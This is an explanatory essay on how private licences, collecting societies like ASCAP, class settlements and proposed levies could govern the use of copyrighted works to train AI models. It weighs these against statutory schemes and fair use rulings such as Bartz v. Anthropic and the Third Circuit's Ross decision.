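# Private bargains over AI: lessons from music licensing societies, the Google Books settlement and AI content deals

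## How private bargains over creative work bind people

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models train them on huge collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. Legislatures in the United States and Britain have left open when a developer needs permission to use this material and what a fair price would be. AI companies and rightsholders (copyright owners, such as authors, songwriters and publishers) have started to answer those questions themselves through licences and lawsuit settlements. These agreements are private bargains because the parties, rather than a legislature, set the terms, even if a court has to approve the result.

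The practical difficulty is the number of owners. According to the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a high-performing model needs billions or trillions of datapoints from many kinds of source, and no single standard lets a developer look up who owns a work found online or what licence it needs. Suppose a hypothetical developer wants five million works and spends $40 on each to find the owner and agree terms. That would cost $200 million, eight times the $25 million due to the owners if a fair price were $5 each.

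Technology companies made this point to the U.S. Copyright Office, whose report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* summarizes their submissions and the replies. Meta argued that a fair royalty for any one work would be tiny, and that nobody could find the owners of material such as internet reviews. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that paying each owner more than a negligible sum would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The Authors Guild replied that companies spending billions on computing can pay for writing too, and the picture agency Getty Images said that licences on the necessary scale were already on sale. All of them have a financial interest in the answer. The Office found that voluntary licensing for AI training was growing, but left open whether it could meet all of the industry's needs. It recommended letting the market develop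 without government intervention for now.

AI developers may not always need permission under U.S. law, because the fair use rule allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission or payment. Courts decide case by case what qualifies, and the U.S. Copyright Office expects that some AI training will qualify and some will not. The two sides therefore often bargain without knowing who would win in court, and a developer that pays is partly paying to avoid that uncertainty.

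### Direct deals, collecting societies and class settlements

Three devices cut the cost of asking, and they differ in whom they bind.

A direct deal is a licence negotiated between one AI company and one rightsholder or media group, and it binds the parties that sign it. Reddit, for example, has licensed its content to OpenAI and Google. The UK government notes that Reddit continues to take action against developers and web scrapers that have no deal with it.

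A collecting society licenses many rightsholders' works together, collects the fees and divides them among the rightsholders. Its licence binds the society's members and the customer. A radio station that pays the American music society ASCAP may play any song in ASCAP's catalogue, but a songwriter who never joined a society has not given the station permission and can still sue it for playing their songs.

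A class settlement ends a lawsuit on behalf of a whole group. Once a court approves it, it binds everyone in the defined group except those who opt out, as the authors' settlement with the AI company Anthropic did in 2026. A novelist in the group who never reads the notice still loses the right to sue over the claims the settlement covers.

Direct deals and collecting societies bind only those who opt in, whereas a class settlement binds everyone in the class who does not opt out. The difference matters most for unclaimed works, whose owners have not come forward. These include orphan works, whose owners cannot be found. A collecting society cannot sign up an owner nobody can find, but a class settlement may bind one.

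Legislation offers two alternatives to a purely private bargain, and both can also bind rightsholders who never agreed to one. With an extended collective licence, a statute extends a society's licence to rightsholders who are not members, usually with a right to opt out. Spain's government drafted one for AI training in 2024 and then withdrew it. A statutory licence goes further, because the law itself grants permission in return for a fee, whether or not the rightsholder agrees. American streaming services have used one for musical works since 2021. The *Annual Report 2025* (2025) of the MLC, which runs the scheme, traces it to a 2018 act of Congress.

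### One fee on its way through a music society

Collecting societies are the oldest of these arrangements still at work in American music. Those that license public performances of music, on air, online or in a bar, are called performing rights organisations (PROs). Songwriters and publishers founded the first American PRO, ASCAP, in 1914, and broadcasters set up its main rival, BMI, in 1939. Songwriters needed a PRO because, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Issues Related to Performing Rights Organizations* (2025) recounts, there were so many dance halls and theatres, and each performance was so brief, that no songwriter could bargain with them all or catch those who did not pay. The same difficulty now troubles AI developers.

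A songwriter who joins ASCAP authorises it to license public performances of her songs, and she registers each song. This mandate is non-exclusive, so she may still license a radio station directly, though this seldom happens, according to the Office's notice. She can belong to only one performing rights organisation (PRO) at a time, and she can leave ASCAP every two years.

ASCAP then sells the station a blanket licence, which covers every work in ASCAP's catalogue for one fee. *Comments of the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (2025) puts the catalogue at over 20 million works. The fee is usually a share of the station's revenue or a flat sum, and does not depend on how much of the catalogue the station plays. For a bar, the price depends on factors such as whether the music is live, how many nights a week there is music and whether customers pay to get in.

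Few stations negotiate rates alone. A committee negotiates for commercial radio, and Music Business Worldwide's *ASCAP paid out a record $1.76bn to songwriters and publishers in 2025* reports that in August 2025 it agreed with ASCAP on higher rates for almost 10,000 stations. If talks fail, either ASCAP or the music user can turn to the rate court, a federal court that sets reasonable fees in disputes between users and ASCAP or BMI. The court has that role because both societies have operated since 1941 under consent decrees, which are settlements between a government and a defendant that a court enforces as orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Music Licensing* (2020) explains that the two decrees grew out of federal antitrust suits. Newer PROs do not operate under consent decrees.

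Once ASCAP has the $1,000, it has to work out whose songs earned it. It counts every performance where counting is cheap compared with the fees at stake, and takes a statistical sample where a full count would cost too much. Outside firms can monitor thousands of radio stations with software that recognises recordings by their sound. Television producers send in cue sheets that list the music in each programme. For small bars even a sample costs too much, so ASCAP distributes their fees based on performances it has counted elsewhere. A band that plays its own songs in such a bar can report its set online to claim payment.

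Each performance ASCAP counts earns a credit. ASCAP describes its method as "agnostic", meaning that within a medium, one performance of an unknown writer's song gets the same base value as one performance of a hit. The U.S. Copyright Office notes, however, that performing rights organizations (PROs) may pay bonuses for hits and different rates for theme tunes and background music.

ASCAP deducts its running costs, about 10% of what it collects, before it pays anyone, so about $900 of the station's $1,000 goes to songwriters and publishers. Music Business Worldwide reported that ASCAP took in $1.945 billion in 2025 and paid out $1.759 billion. An older explanation by ASCAP calls the next step "follow the dollar", meaning that money from television goes to works performed on television, and likewise for other media. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the radio pool holds $9 million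 and the count yields 90 million credits. Each credit is then worth ten cents, and a song with 500 credits earns $50. The songwriter can collect her share directly from the PRO, separately from her publisher's.

ASCAP pays a member for a performance only if she has registered the song, the user had a licence, someone reported the performance, and ASCAP could match the report to its records. Members elect a board of 12 writers and 12 publishers, which decides how to divide the money, and its rules bind members by contract. The consent decree does not currently regulate that division. ASCAP wrote this account while arguing against further regulation, so its description of how the system works is more useful than its praise for it.

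### How an American class settlement is made

A collecting society needs a signature from each member. In a class action, one or a few people sue for everyone in the same position, most of whom have never met the lawyers. Rule 23 in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* lists four conditions for allowing this in federal court. The group must be too large for each person to join the suit, and its members must share questions of law or fact. The people who sue must have claims typical of the group's and must protect its interests fairly and adequately.

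In an invented case, a company copied 10,000 books without permission and offers $10 million to end the suit. The two sides first need a class definition, which sets out exactly who is in the group, perhaps everyone who owns the copyright in a book on an agreed list. An author whose book is missing from the list gets no money but gives nothing up.

The lawyers then take their draft to the judge, who decides whether approval is likely enough to justify notifying the class. If so, the class is notified. The wording reprinted in Appellate Strategist (2010) requires "the best notice that is practicable", written in plain language and including individual notice to everyone the parties can identify with reasonable effort. For authors this might mean a letter or an email, with advertisements to reach those whose addresses are unknown.

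Class members now have to choose by a deadline. Those who file a claim collect their share, $1,000 a book before legal fees and costs. Those who opt out get nothing from the fund but keep their right to sue alone. Any member who thinks the sum is too low can stay in and object, according to the rule's text in OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 23*. If the judge approves the deal, it binds members who never heard of the case as firmly as those who filed claims. In some cases the judge can insist on a second chance to opt out, once members can see the terms.

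Under the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (NCLC, 2019), as amended in 2018, a judge can approve a class settlement only after a fairness hearing and only on finding it "fair, reasonable, and adequate". Among other things, the judge must consider whether the lawyers and lead plaintiffs represented the class properly and whether the deal treats members equitably. The judge can approve or reject the settlement but does not rewrite its terms.

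The company pays $10 million for the release, the clause that says which legal claims the group gives up. A narrow release might cover only the copying of the listed books up to a certain date. If the release also covers later uses, the settlement starts to work like a licence that most of the owners never signed.

### Three tests of legitimacy

Whether such arrangements should govern AI depends on more than whether they save money. Legitimacy here means passing three tests:

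- The people whom the bargain binds agreed to it or had fair representation.
- An independent body can review the terms.
- Outsiders keep their rights and have some recourse.

No court or statute sets out these criteria together. They are the standard used in the sections that follow, and someone who cared most about cheap access to training data would choose a different one.

The tests can conflict with the interests of those who pay. Since no songwriter has to join a PRO, a venue can buy a licence from every PRO in the country and still perform a song that none of them covers. The First Church of Christ, Scientist made this complaint in a public inquiry into PROs, which the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) summarised in a letter to Congress. The gap shows the third test working as intended for songwriters who stay out, but it leaves venues with a legal risk that no amount of licensing removes.

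The same inquiry shows that a bargain can be lawful without being widely accepted. American PROs have operated for more than a century, and nobody seriously doubts that they may license music. Yet more than 450 small businesses signed a letter complaining of extra costs as new PROs entered the market. Television stations objected that when a fourth PRO arrived, they had to buy a fourth licence to keep the same coverage. Thousands of songwriters wrote to defend the system, but over 4,600 of their comments were nearly identical and came from a campaign that ASCAP had organised, so the number of comments is weak evidence of how satisfied songwriters are.

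Even the outcome is in dispute. Music Business Worldwide wrote that the Copyright Office had "reaffirmed" that the market was working, but the Office was more guarded in its letter. It repeated its long-standing dislike of statutory licences except where a market cannot work, and presented the rest as a summary of commenters' views. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Issues Related to Performing Rights Organizations* page says the letter makes no new policy recommendations.

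A bargain can be unlawful even when the parties agree to it. Google and the groups representing authors and publishers all wanted the Google Books settlement, but a federal judge rejected it in 2011.

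## The case for letting private bargains lead

Supporters of private bargaining argue that when thousands of owners and users need to trade, the people in the trade should try to work out terms first, and the legislature should step in only if that fails. They can still accept that courts should sometimes reject a settlement. The legal scholar Robert Merges made an influential academic case for this view in the 1990s, when multimedia was the new industry that needed content.

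### Merges's theory of licensing institutions

Merges built on a distinction that the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed had drawn between two ways of protecting a right. Under a property rule, nobody may use a work unless the owner agrees, so the owner can name a price or refuse. Under a liability rule, anyone may use the work by paying a price that a court or legislature sets. Statutory licences are liability rules, and many experts in the 1990s wanted more of them because they seemed to ensure that owners were paid without making users bargain with each one.

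In *Contracting into liability rules*, Merges (1996) argued that these proposals rested on a faulty theory. Strong rights make it risky to use a work without permission, so users have to approach the owners. If the two sides expect to deal with each other repeatedly, they have reason to build an organisation that handles the bargaining for everyone. The organisation makes owners easier to find and adopts rules for pricing each member's works. A customer can then use anything in the catalogue at the going rate, much as under a statutory licence, except that people in the trade wrote the pricing rules and can change them. The owners have moved by contract from a property rule to a liability rule.

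Merges drew on examples from several industries, including ASCAP and BMI in music and the patent pools of car and aircraft manufacturers, in which companies combined their patents so that each could use them all. At the time, it was an open question whether Congress should create a statutory licence for the digital content that multimedia companies needed. Merges advised against it, arguing that existing rights would force the industry to invest in its own institutions and that there were signs it had already started. People who would now leave AI licensing to the market are making much the same forecast.

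A negotiated price might work better than a statutory one. For example, if a statute set a fee of $5 for training on any book, a company building a medical model would pay $5 for a textbook it values at $50, and the publisher could not hold out for more. Under a property rule, the two could settle on $30, and a collecting society could raise its rate for textbooks the following year without an act of Congress.

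Mark Lemley, another legal scholar, wrote in *Contracting Around Liability Rules* (2012) that this apparent asymmetry had convinced many people that property rules were superior. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, Lemley answered that parties can also bargain around a bad liability rule. If the statutory fee is too high, the owner can accept less, and may take $2 for a pamphlet that nobody would license at $5. If the fee is too low, the owner needs something extra to sell, such as clean files or early access. *Super-Statutory Contracting*, by the legal scholar Kristelia García, describes rightsholders who faced statutory licences and negotiated more protection than the law gave them. A wrong statutory price is therefore easier to bargain around than Merges's argument implies. *The Winding Stream* (2010) also reports a view that statutory licences can help bargaining,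 because they push each side to reveal what it thinks the right is worth.

Merges's mechanism also works only under certain conditions. Users have little reason to pay unless they believe a court would stop or punish them for using works without permission. Owners and users must deal with each other often enough to recover the cost of building an organisation. Joining must also take little time and money. An illustrator who would have to spend two days registering drawings to earn $5 a year will stay out, and the society won't be able to license her work. Merges wrote explicitly about strong rights and "repeat players"; the need for easy membership follows from the same reasoning.

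### The collecting-society model applied to AI

In *Collective Management*, Gervais and Finlay (2026) argue for using this model in AI. Daniel Gervais is a law professor at Vanderbilt University and Erin Finlay is a partner in a law firm. The paper appears on the website of the Copyright Clearance Center, an American collecting society for text. The Center already sells businesses a licence covering some AI uses, so it has a direct stake in the conclusion.

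Gervais and Finlay start from the problem that when bargaining costs more than a work is worth, the user either gives up or copies the work without paying. A collecting society can prevent both by making permission cheap to get. They do not want it to replace direct deals, which they think suit valuable works with a well-defined use, such as a novel that a film studio wants to adapt. In AI, a direct deal suits a large news group like News Corp, whose archive is valuable enough to attract a developer and win good terms. Direct deals are a poor fit when a developer wants millions of books from nearly as many authors. A society can offer that developer one contract and collect money for authors whom no developer would ever approach individually.

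More than 50 lawsuits about AI training and outputs were pending in the United States by October 2025, and Gervais and Finlay expected the uncertainty to last several more years. A ruling in one country also does not bind courts in another, while a licence can cover several countries and remains valid however a court later defines fair use.

This comparison makes lawsuits and licences look more like alternatives than they are. Gervais and Finlay themselves note that litigation can end in a deal, and give authors' settlement with Anthropic as an example. A developer that expected no lawsuits would have much less reason to buy a licence from a society.

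Merges's theory also fits some AI uses better than others. A radio station plays songs every day and needs permission every year, but a developer may copy a book only once to train a model. Engine, which argued on behalf of startups, told the U.S. Copyright Office that collective licensing had worked best for similar transactions among repeat players, and that AI training does not fit that pattern. The objection is weaker for chatbots that fetch current articles to answer questions, because each new query can involve another use.

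Gervais and Finlay accept that societies need better databases, ways to track how models use works, and probably clearer authority from their members to license AI uses. Tracking may be the hardest. ASCAP can divide its money because it has data on what stations play. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag points out in an essay for the website ProMarket that nobody can reliably trace which books or images most influenced an AI system's output, so a society for language models might have no better option than paying equal shares. Gervais and Finlay list new AI licences from societies in Britain, the United States and Australia, which is good evidence that societies want to sell. But they give no figures for what those licences have earned, so the list is weak evidence that developers want to buy.

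### Why the Copyright Office prefers voluntary licences

Long before AI training was an issue, the U.S. Copyright Office decided that statutory licences are only for markets that cannot work. One reason is the principle that authors should control who uses their work, which a statutory licence prevents. The other reasons are practical, since hearings to set fees can take years and cost participants large sums in legal fees, and many licences have needed long and complicated regulations.

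The Office also warns that these licences are very hard to remove. Congress created one for music in 1909 because it feared a monopoly in player-piano rolls. When Congress was rewriting copyright law in the 1960s, record producers told it they could not accept losing the licence. Streaming services now use a descendant of that licence. This history supports Merges better than the underpriced textbook does. Companies can sometimes bargain around a bad fee, but an industry that has grown up around a statutory licence will defend it after the original reason for it has gone.

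When the Office asked for views on AI, few people on either side wanted a statutory licence. Record companies expected it to set below-market rates, and music publishers objected to losing the choice of whom to deal with. Technology groups argued that training needs no licence because it doesn't infringe anyone's rights. Congress can conclude that a statutory licence would have little support, but not that both sides favour voluntary licensing, since the technology groups think no licence is necessary.

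In its 2025 report on AI training, the Office recommended leaving the market alone for now. Voluntary licensing seemed most workable for valuable material that developers can license in bulk, such as popular music and stock photographs, and in fields with few owners. Separate collecting societies could set terms for different kinds of work, and small developers could pay a share of their revenue instead of a large sum upfront. The Office noted that courts have accepted blanket licences when customers could still license directly from the owners, and it asked the Justice Department for guidance on antitrust.

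If the market fails for a particular kind of work, the Office would consider an extended collective licence. It regards this as less intrusive than a statutory licence, because owners could opt out and a licensing society would still negotiate the price. The Office therefore starts by preferring private bargains, but evidence from a given market could change its view.

The Office released the report in May 2025 as a "pre-publication version". According to HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025), Shira Perlmutter, who then led the Office, says she lost her post the next day, and it was unclear whether new leadership would embrace the report. The U.S. Copyright Office still repeated the general policy in its November 2025 letter to Congress about music. The letter also restated four principles for music licensing, including fair pay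 for creators, reliable data on who owns what, and payment records that rightsholders can see, all of which can be missing from a market free of government intervention.

### Licensing as a help to AI developers

The Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners, goes further and argues that licensing is good for AI itself. Its representative, Kupferschmid (2026), titled a piece *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*. In comments to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Alliance called licences a normal cost of doing business and said that an AI tool has no value without the works it learned from. It said developers should have to ask permission even when they need a great many works, since excusing them would reward companies for copying more. It added that even tiny royalties can add up to considerable sums at large volumes.

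Others who sell content argue that developers compete on the quality of their models, and that rightsholders can supply text that is recent, well edited and free of errors. A developer may give such material extra weight in training. If this is right, some licensing would continue even if courts decided that nobody had to pay, because licences give developers better text as well as legal protection.

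Some models are trained only on owned or licensed material. Adobe describes its image generator Firefly this way, and an organisation called Fairly Trained certifies models that use no copyrighted work without a licence. Most of the models it has certified make music. For text, 273 Ventures assembled more than two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that it says developers may lawfully use for commercial training. Its creators recommend the collection mainly for small or specialised models. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Sag. The Alliance can fairly say that licensing supports some AI development, but these examples do not show that it could supply the largest general-purpose models.

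### Bargaining when nobody knows whether a licence is necessary

The weakest part of the case is its assumption that everyone knows who holds which rights. Kupferschmid wrote in June 2026 that rightsholders had filed over 100 lawsuits against AI companies, and that most depended on fair use. Uncertainty about fair use directly affects the price of a licence.

Suppose a developer expects to owe $30 million if it loses a copyright case over books, and puts the chance of losing at 40%. Leaving legal costs aside, a licence that removes the risk is worth $12 million to it. If another company then wins a similar case and the estimated chance of losing falls to 10%, the same licence is worth $3 million, even though the books are just as useful as before. The U.S. Copyright Office says more generally that unsettled law may be distorting the market in both directions, as some companies buy licences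 to be safe and others rely on fair use and buy none.

The deals can also affect fair use rulings, because courts consider the harm to a work's market, which may include lost licensing income. As Sag notes, the practicality of licensing may therefore help determine whether training without a licence is fair. This gives rightsholders a reason to sign deals that show a working market, and developers a reason to describe their payments as the price of access to a website or archive, so early prices are poor evidence of what developers would pay in a settled market.

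Gervais and Finlay treat the legal uncertainty as a reason to buy a licence, which protects the developer however the cases end. That is sensible for a single purchase, but it is a weak basis for the lasting institutions Merges had in mind, because one appeal court ruling could remove most customers' main reason to renew. In Merges's own theory, strong rights come before the institutions. A court or legislature may therefore have to decide whether training requires permission before private bargains can create those institutions.

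### García on the people outside the deal

Private bargains can cause a different problem even when rights are clear. *Private Copyright Reform* (García 2013) studied companies that negotiated their own terms instead of using an available statutory licence. A review in Jotwell describes its two case studies, both from digital music, as sometimes promising and sometimes troubling. García agreed that the private deals could be more efficient than the statute, but found that the savings could come at the expense of people who had not signed them.

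Suppose that under a statutory licence an online radio service owes $100, half to the record company and half to the performers. The service and the record company then agree that the service will pay the company $70 and the performers nothing. The service saves $30 and the company gains $20, while the performers lose $50 in a deal they had no part in negotiating. An early abstract of the article, reproduced in *Recommended reading private copyright* (Tushnet, 2013), lists songwriters, recording artists, musicians and vocalists as the people at risk.

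Secrecy adds to the damage. If the service had also promised the company $40 of free advertising, an official who saw only the $70 would underestimate the market price and might set the next statutory fee too low. García also feared that once powerful companies had negotiated their own terms, smaller ones would be left with a weaker statutory system.

No American statute sets a fee for AI training, so AI deals cannot take away a statutory royalty as the music deals could. But authors who have signed over their rights can still miss out on money. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) points out that the company holding those rights usually does the licensing, and that the author may receive nothing extra. García's worry about secret terms also largely applies to AI deals, since courts and negotiators will look to existing deals for a market price.

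Defenders of private bargains reply that the parties can revise a contract much faster than Congress can revise a statute. The Nashville Songwriters Association International told the U.S. Copyright Office that a statutory licence designed for today's AI would be obsolete before it took effect. The long life of the piano-roll licence supports this argument, and García concedes that comprehensive copyright reform would be slow "at best". But speed mostly helps the people who can reopen the contract. The performers in the example have no say in the next version either, and a quick revision could leave them worse off.

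García would still let companies negotiate around statutory licences, with two modest changes to the law to protect outsiders. In a later essay for ProMarket about AI developers that buy exclusive access to large archives, she proposes allowing exclusivity for a limited time, perhaps six months, after which any developer could use the material for a statutory fee. The fee would be somewhat less attractive than a well-negotiated price, to encourage the parties to reach their own agreement. Only an exclusive deal would trigger the rule. Merges expected strong property rights to get companies to negotiate, whereas García would use the prospect of a mediocre statutory fee.

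## The case for public rules or free use instead

García would keep private deals and use a statutory fee to keep them in check. Other critics doubt that private deals should be the main approach. Some want the law to set a payment that every AI developer must make. Others think developers should be free to train on published work without a licence, which would leave much less to bargain over. Either way, a legislature or a court would decide. Judge Denny Chin, who rejected the Google Books settlement, thought such questions belonged to Congress.

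### Open Future's plan for a levy

European Union law already lets AI developers use a great deal of material without paying. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) unless the owner has opted out. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), an AI developer needs permission once an owner has opted out in an appropriate way, such as a machine-readable notice on a website. Owners therefore get paid only if they opt out and a developer thinks the work is worth negotiating for.

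*Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, proposes replacing this opt-out with a compulsory payment. Open Future published the paper in November for a Commission consultation. The Commission wants creators to earn more from AI and developers to get content more easily. Open Future argues that these aims conflict, because stricter opt-outs leave developers with less data and wider exceptions leave more owners unpaid.

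Open Future does not expect licensing to resolve the conflict. It argues that even a licensing market that worked well could not cover most of the content in training data, and that the deals that do happen are between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders. A newspaper group can get a meeting with OpenAI, but the owner of a recipe blog cannot, and a small AI company cannot get a meeting with the newspaper group to license its archive on similar terms.

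Under the plan, a company owes money once it sells access, on the EU market, to a model trained on publicly available content. This applies wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. Copyright law is territorial, so without this rule a developer could copy works in a country with looser rules and sell the resulting model in Europe. Research and releasing a model under an open-source licence are exempt, but a company that sells access to an open-source model has to pay.

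The company pays a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single European fund. Collecting societies distribute the larger part to creators and other rightsholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share goes to those who look after public knowledge, such as libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Creators cannot waive their claim to payment, and only collecting societies can manage it. This partly addresses García's worry about record companies bargaining away performers' money, since no contract could make performers give up their guaranteed share.

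In return, owners lose the right to opt out of training for anything they make publicly available. They can still put work behind a paywall, which keeps it outside the scheme, and license it directly. The plan also doesn't cover chatbots that fetch current articles to answer a question. Private bargains would therefore continue for some of the most valuable material, and the levy would cover the open web, where bargaining is hardest.

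Open Future consulted two European developers, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, but says the proposal is its own. It calls the paper a basis for discussion and leaves several matters undecided, including how large the shares in the fund would be and where the exemption for open models ends.

### Mistral, the European Parliament and India

Mistral, the French AI developer, had already asked for a levy in March 2026. In *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, its chief executive, Mensch, complained that American and Chinese companies train partly on European content under permissive rules, while European developers face a fragmented legal environment. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) reports the argument that a levy would give developers legal certainty and creators an income. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its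 Content* puts the rate at about 1% to 1.5% of revenue, in exchange for the right to train on anything freely accessible online. Mistral would benefit from the levy also applying to foreign companies operating in Europe.

Mensch's fund has a different purpose from Open Future's. AFP reported that the money would go into "investing in new content creation" and supporting Europe's cultural sectors. A retired novelist whose books helped to train a model might get nothing from such a fund, while a producer making a film could get a grant. That may be good cultural policy, but it is closer to a tax that pays for subsidies than to a payment for using someone's work.

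The European Parliament also wants new rules, but the resolution it adopted on 10 March does not support a levy of this kind. Parliament opposed any system that gives developers a global licence for training in return for a flat-rate payment (European Parliament, 2026). It said rightsholders must stay free to refuse and to set their own price, and it asked the Commission to help each sector set up voluntary collective licences. The resolution, which is not legislation, passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*.

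The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), which its legal affairs committee prepared before the vote, would use the law to strengthen copyright owners' bargaining position. It says that neither side of the market is providing workable solutions, and calls for developers to publish an itemised list of the protected works they used. If a developer failed to meet the transparency rules, a court would presume that it had used the owner's work, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. At present, an author may be unable to sue or ask for a fee because nobody outside the company knows what is in the training data.

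This is closer to Merges than to Mensch, because the law would make the rights enforceable and let the parties set the price. The American essay *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a more direct approach, a new exclusive right to license AI training called a "learnright". The Commission told Parliament that it was reviewing the copyright directive and would explore measures to make licensing easier.

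India's government has published the most far-reaching compulsory scheme. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* describes a December 2025 working paper that would let developers train, "as a matter of right", on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, in return for royalties fixed under statute. The government committee behind the paper rejected both a free exception and voluntary licensing, as the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) explains. Developers would pay royalties based on revenue, starting only when they launched a commercial product, according to the Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025). A new central body would collect the money. Owners could not opt out and would have to register their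 works to be paid, as Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) notes.

The plan has since stalled. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had not yet prepared one.

The Delhi High Court read the existing law differently. In July 2026 it refused the news agency ANI a temporary order against OpenAI, according to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. Justice Amit Bansal's preliminary view was that OpenAI's training on ANI's articles fell under an exception in Indian copyright law, and that building a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources. That is a good argument against thousands of separate licences,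 but the committee's single compulsory licence would avoid that problem. The ruling is provisional, and an opinion piece, Hindustan Times' *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026), warned developers against reading too much into it.

### Losing the right to refuse, and setting the rate

A compulsory scheme takes away the owner's right to refuse. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* criticises the Indian plan for having no opt-out, setting rates centrally and paying only for registered works. An Indian poet who never registered her work could not refuse and would receive nothing. This would be worse for her than an extended collective licence, which usually lets owners opt out.

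Open Future's plan is gentler because creators can still refuse by putting their work behind a paywall. But a paywall also keeps out readers, so an illustrator who needs a public portfolio to find clients could not use one and would in practice have to accept the levy.

Supporters of a levy can answer that the existing right to refuse is often worth little. The European Parliament's committee calls current opt-out systems "often impractical" and says developers have ignored them. For a creator who would never get a direct deal, a small guaranteed payment may well be better than an opt-out that developers ignore. But a creator who objects to AI and does not want the money would be worse off giving up the right to refuse in exchange for a payment.

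The other difficulty is setting the rate. To use invented figures, a developer with €800 million of European revenue would pay €8 million under a 1% levy. If 70% of that (€5.6 million) went to creators and the model was trained on 40 million works, each work would earn 14 cents. It is hard to say whether 14 cents is fair, because the open web has no market price to compare it with, and none will form once a levy covers it. Deals for paywalled archives provide some guidance, but a developer presumably pays more for those because it cannot get them any other way.

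With a single percentage, a song generator would also pay the same share of revenue as a model that mainly writes software, even if it relies far more on other people's work. Some companies don't sell access to their models because they build them into a search engine or an office program. Open Future lists how to measure use for what it calls "deemed model access" among its open questions. The answer could determine whether the largest technology companies pay a lot or very little.

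Agrawal (2026), in *A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI*, argues that the committee behind the Indian plan designed a remedy without showing that AI training wrongs anyone under existing copyright law. Agrawal also thinks the plan would harm the copyright owners it is supposed to help.

### The case for training without a licence

People who think training should be free start from the limits of copyright, which protects the way an author expresses something but not the facts, ideas or style that a reader picks up. On this view, a model that learns patterns from a million novels without reproducing them has taken nothing that belonged to the novelists. AI companies have an obvious interest in this argument, but others make it too. In the Library Copyright Alliance's *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief*, library groups, the Internet Archive and the Electronic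 Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, support a small AI company in court.

In the United States, the argument for free use is based on the fair use doctrine. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the work. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose and does not just replace the original.

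Two federal judges in California applied this test to language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was highly transformative and therefore fair. The authors had not claimed that Anthropic's model, Claude, gave users copies of their books. They did argue that it would produce a flood of competing works, but the judge replied that this was no different from complaining about schools teaching children to write. He also found it fair to buy printed books and scan them for training. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library, which he held was not fair use. Anthropic avoided a trial over the piracy by settling.

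Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on much narrower grounds. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, and they lost because they offered almost no evidence that this harmed the market for those books. Judge Chhabria thought that better-prepared authors would often win. A model that can produce endless romance novels may reduce sales of novels by human writers even if it never copies a sentence, and he thought this "market dilution" could decide a case. He also thought that companies would find a way to pay for the books if they needed them as much as they claimed.

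The judges therefore disagreed about the most important question, whether competition from AI output counts against fair use. But both refused to treat lost fees for training licences as a harm to the authors. Judge Chhabria reasoned that counting them would make the test circular, because an owner can always say that the user should have paid. If other courts follow the two judges, signing more deals will strengthen the owners' legal position less than many rightsholders hope.

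### What the Third Circuit decided in Ross

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup that had built an AI search tool for lawyers to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Ross trained the tool partly on memos that drew on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law in court decisions. A trial judge had ruled for Thomson Reuters in February 2025, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* recounts. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the Third Circuit's decision the first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

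The ruling is narrower than it may sound. Ross used the headnotes to build a direct competitor to Westlaw, their source. Its search engine pointed lawyers to court decisions, whereas a chatbot writes new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court took care to say the case was not about generative AI. The ruling also does not bind the California courts, which answer to a different appeals court.

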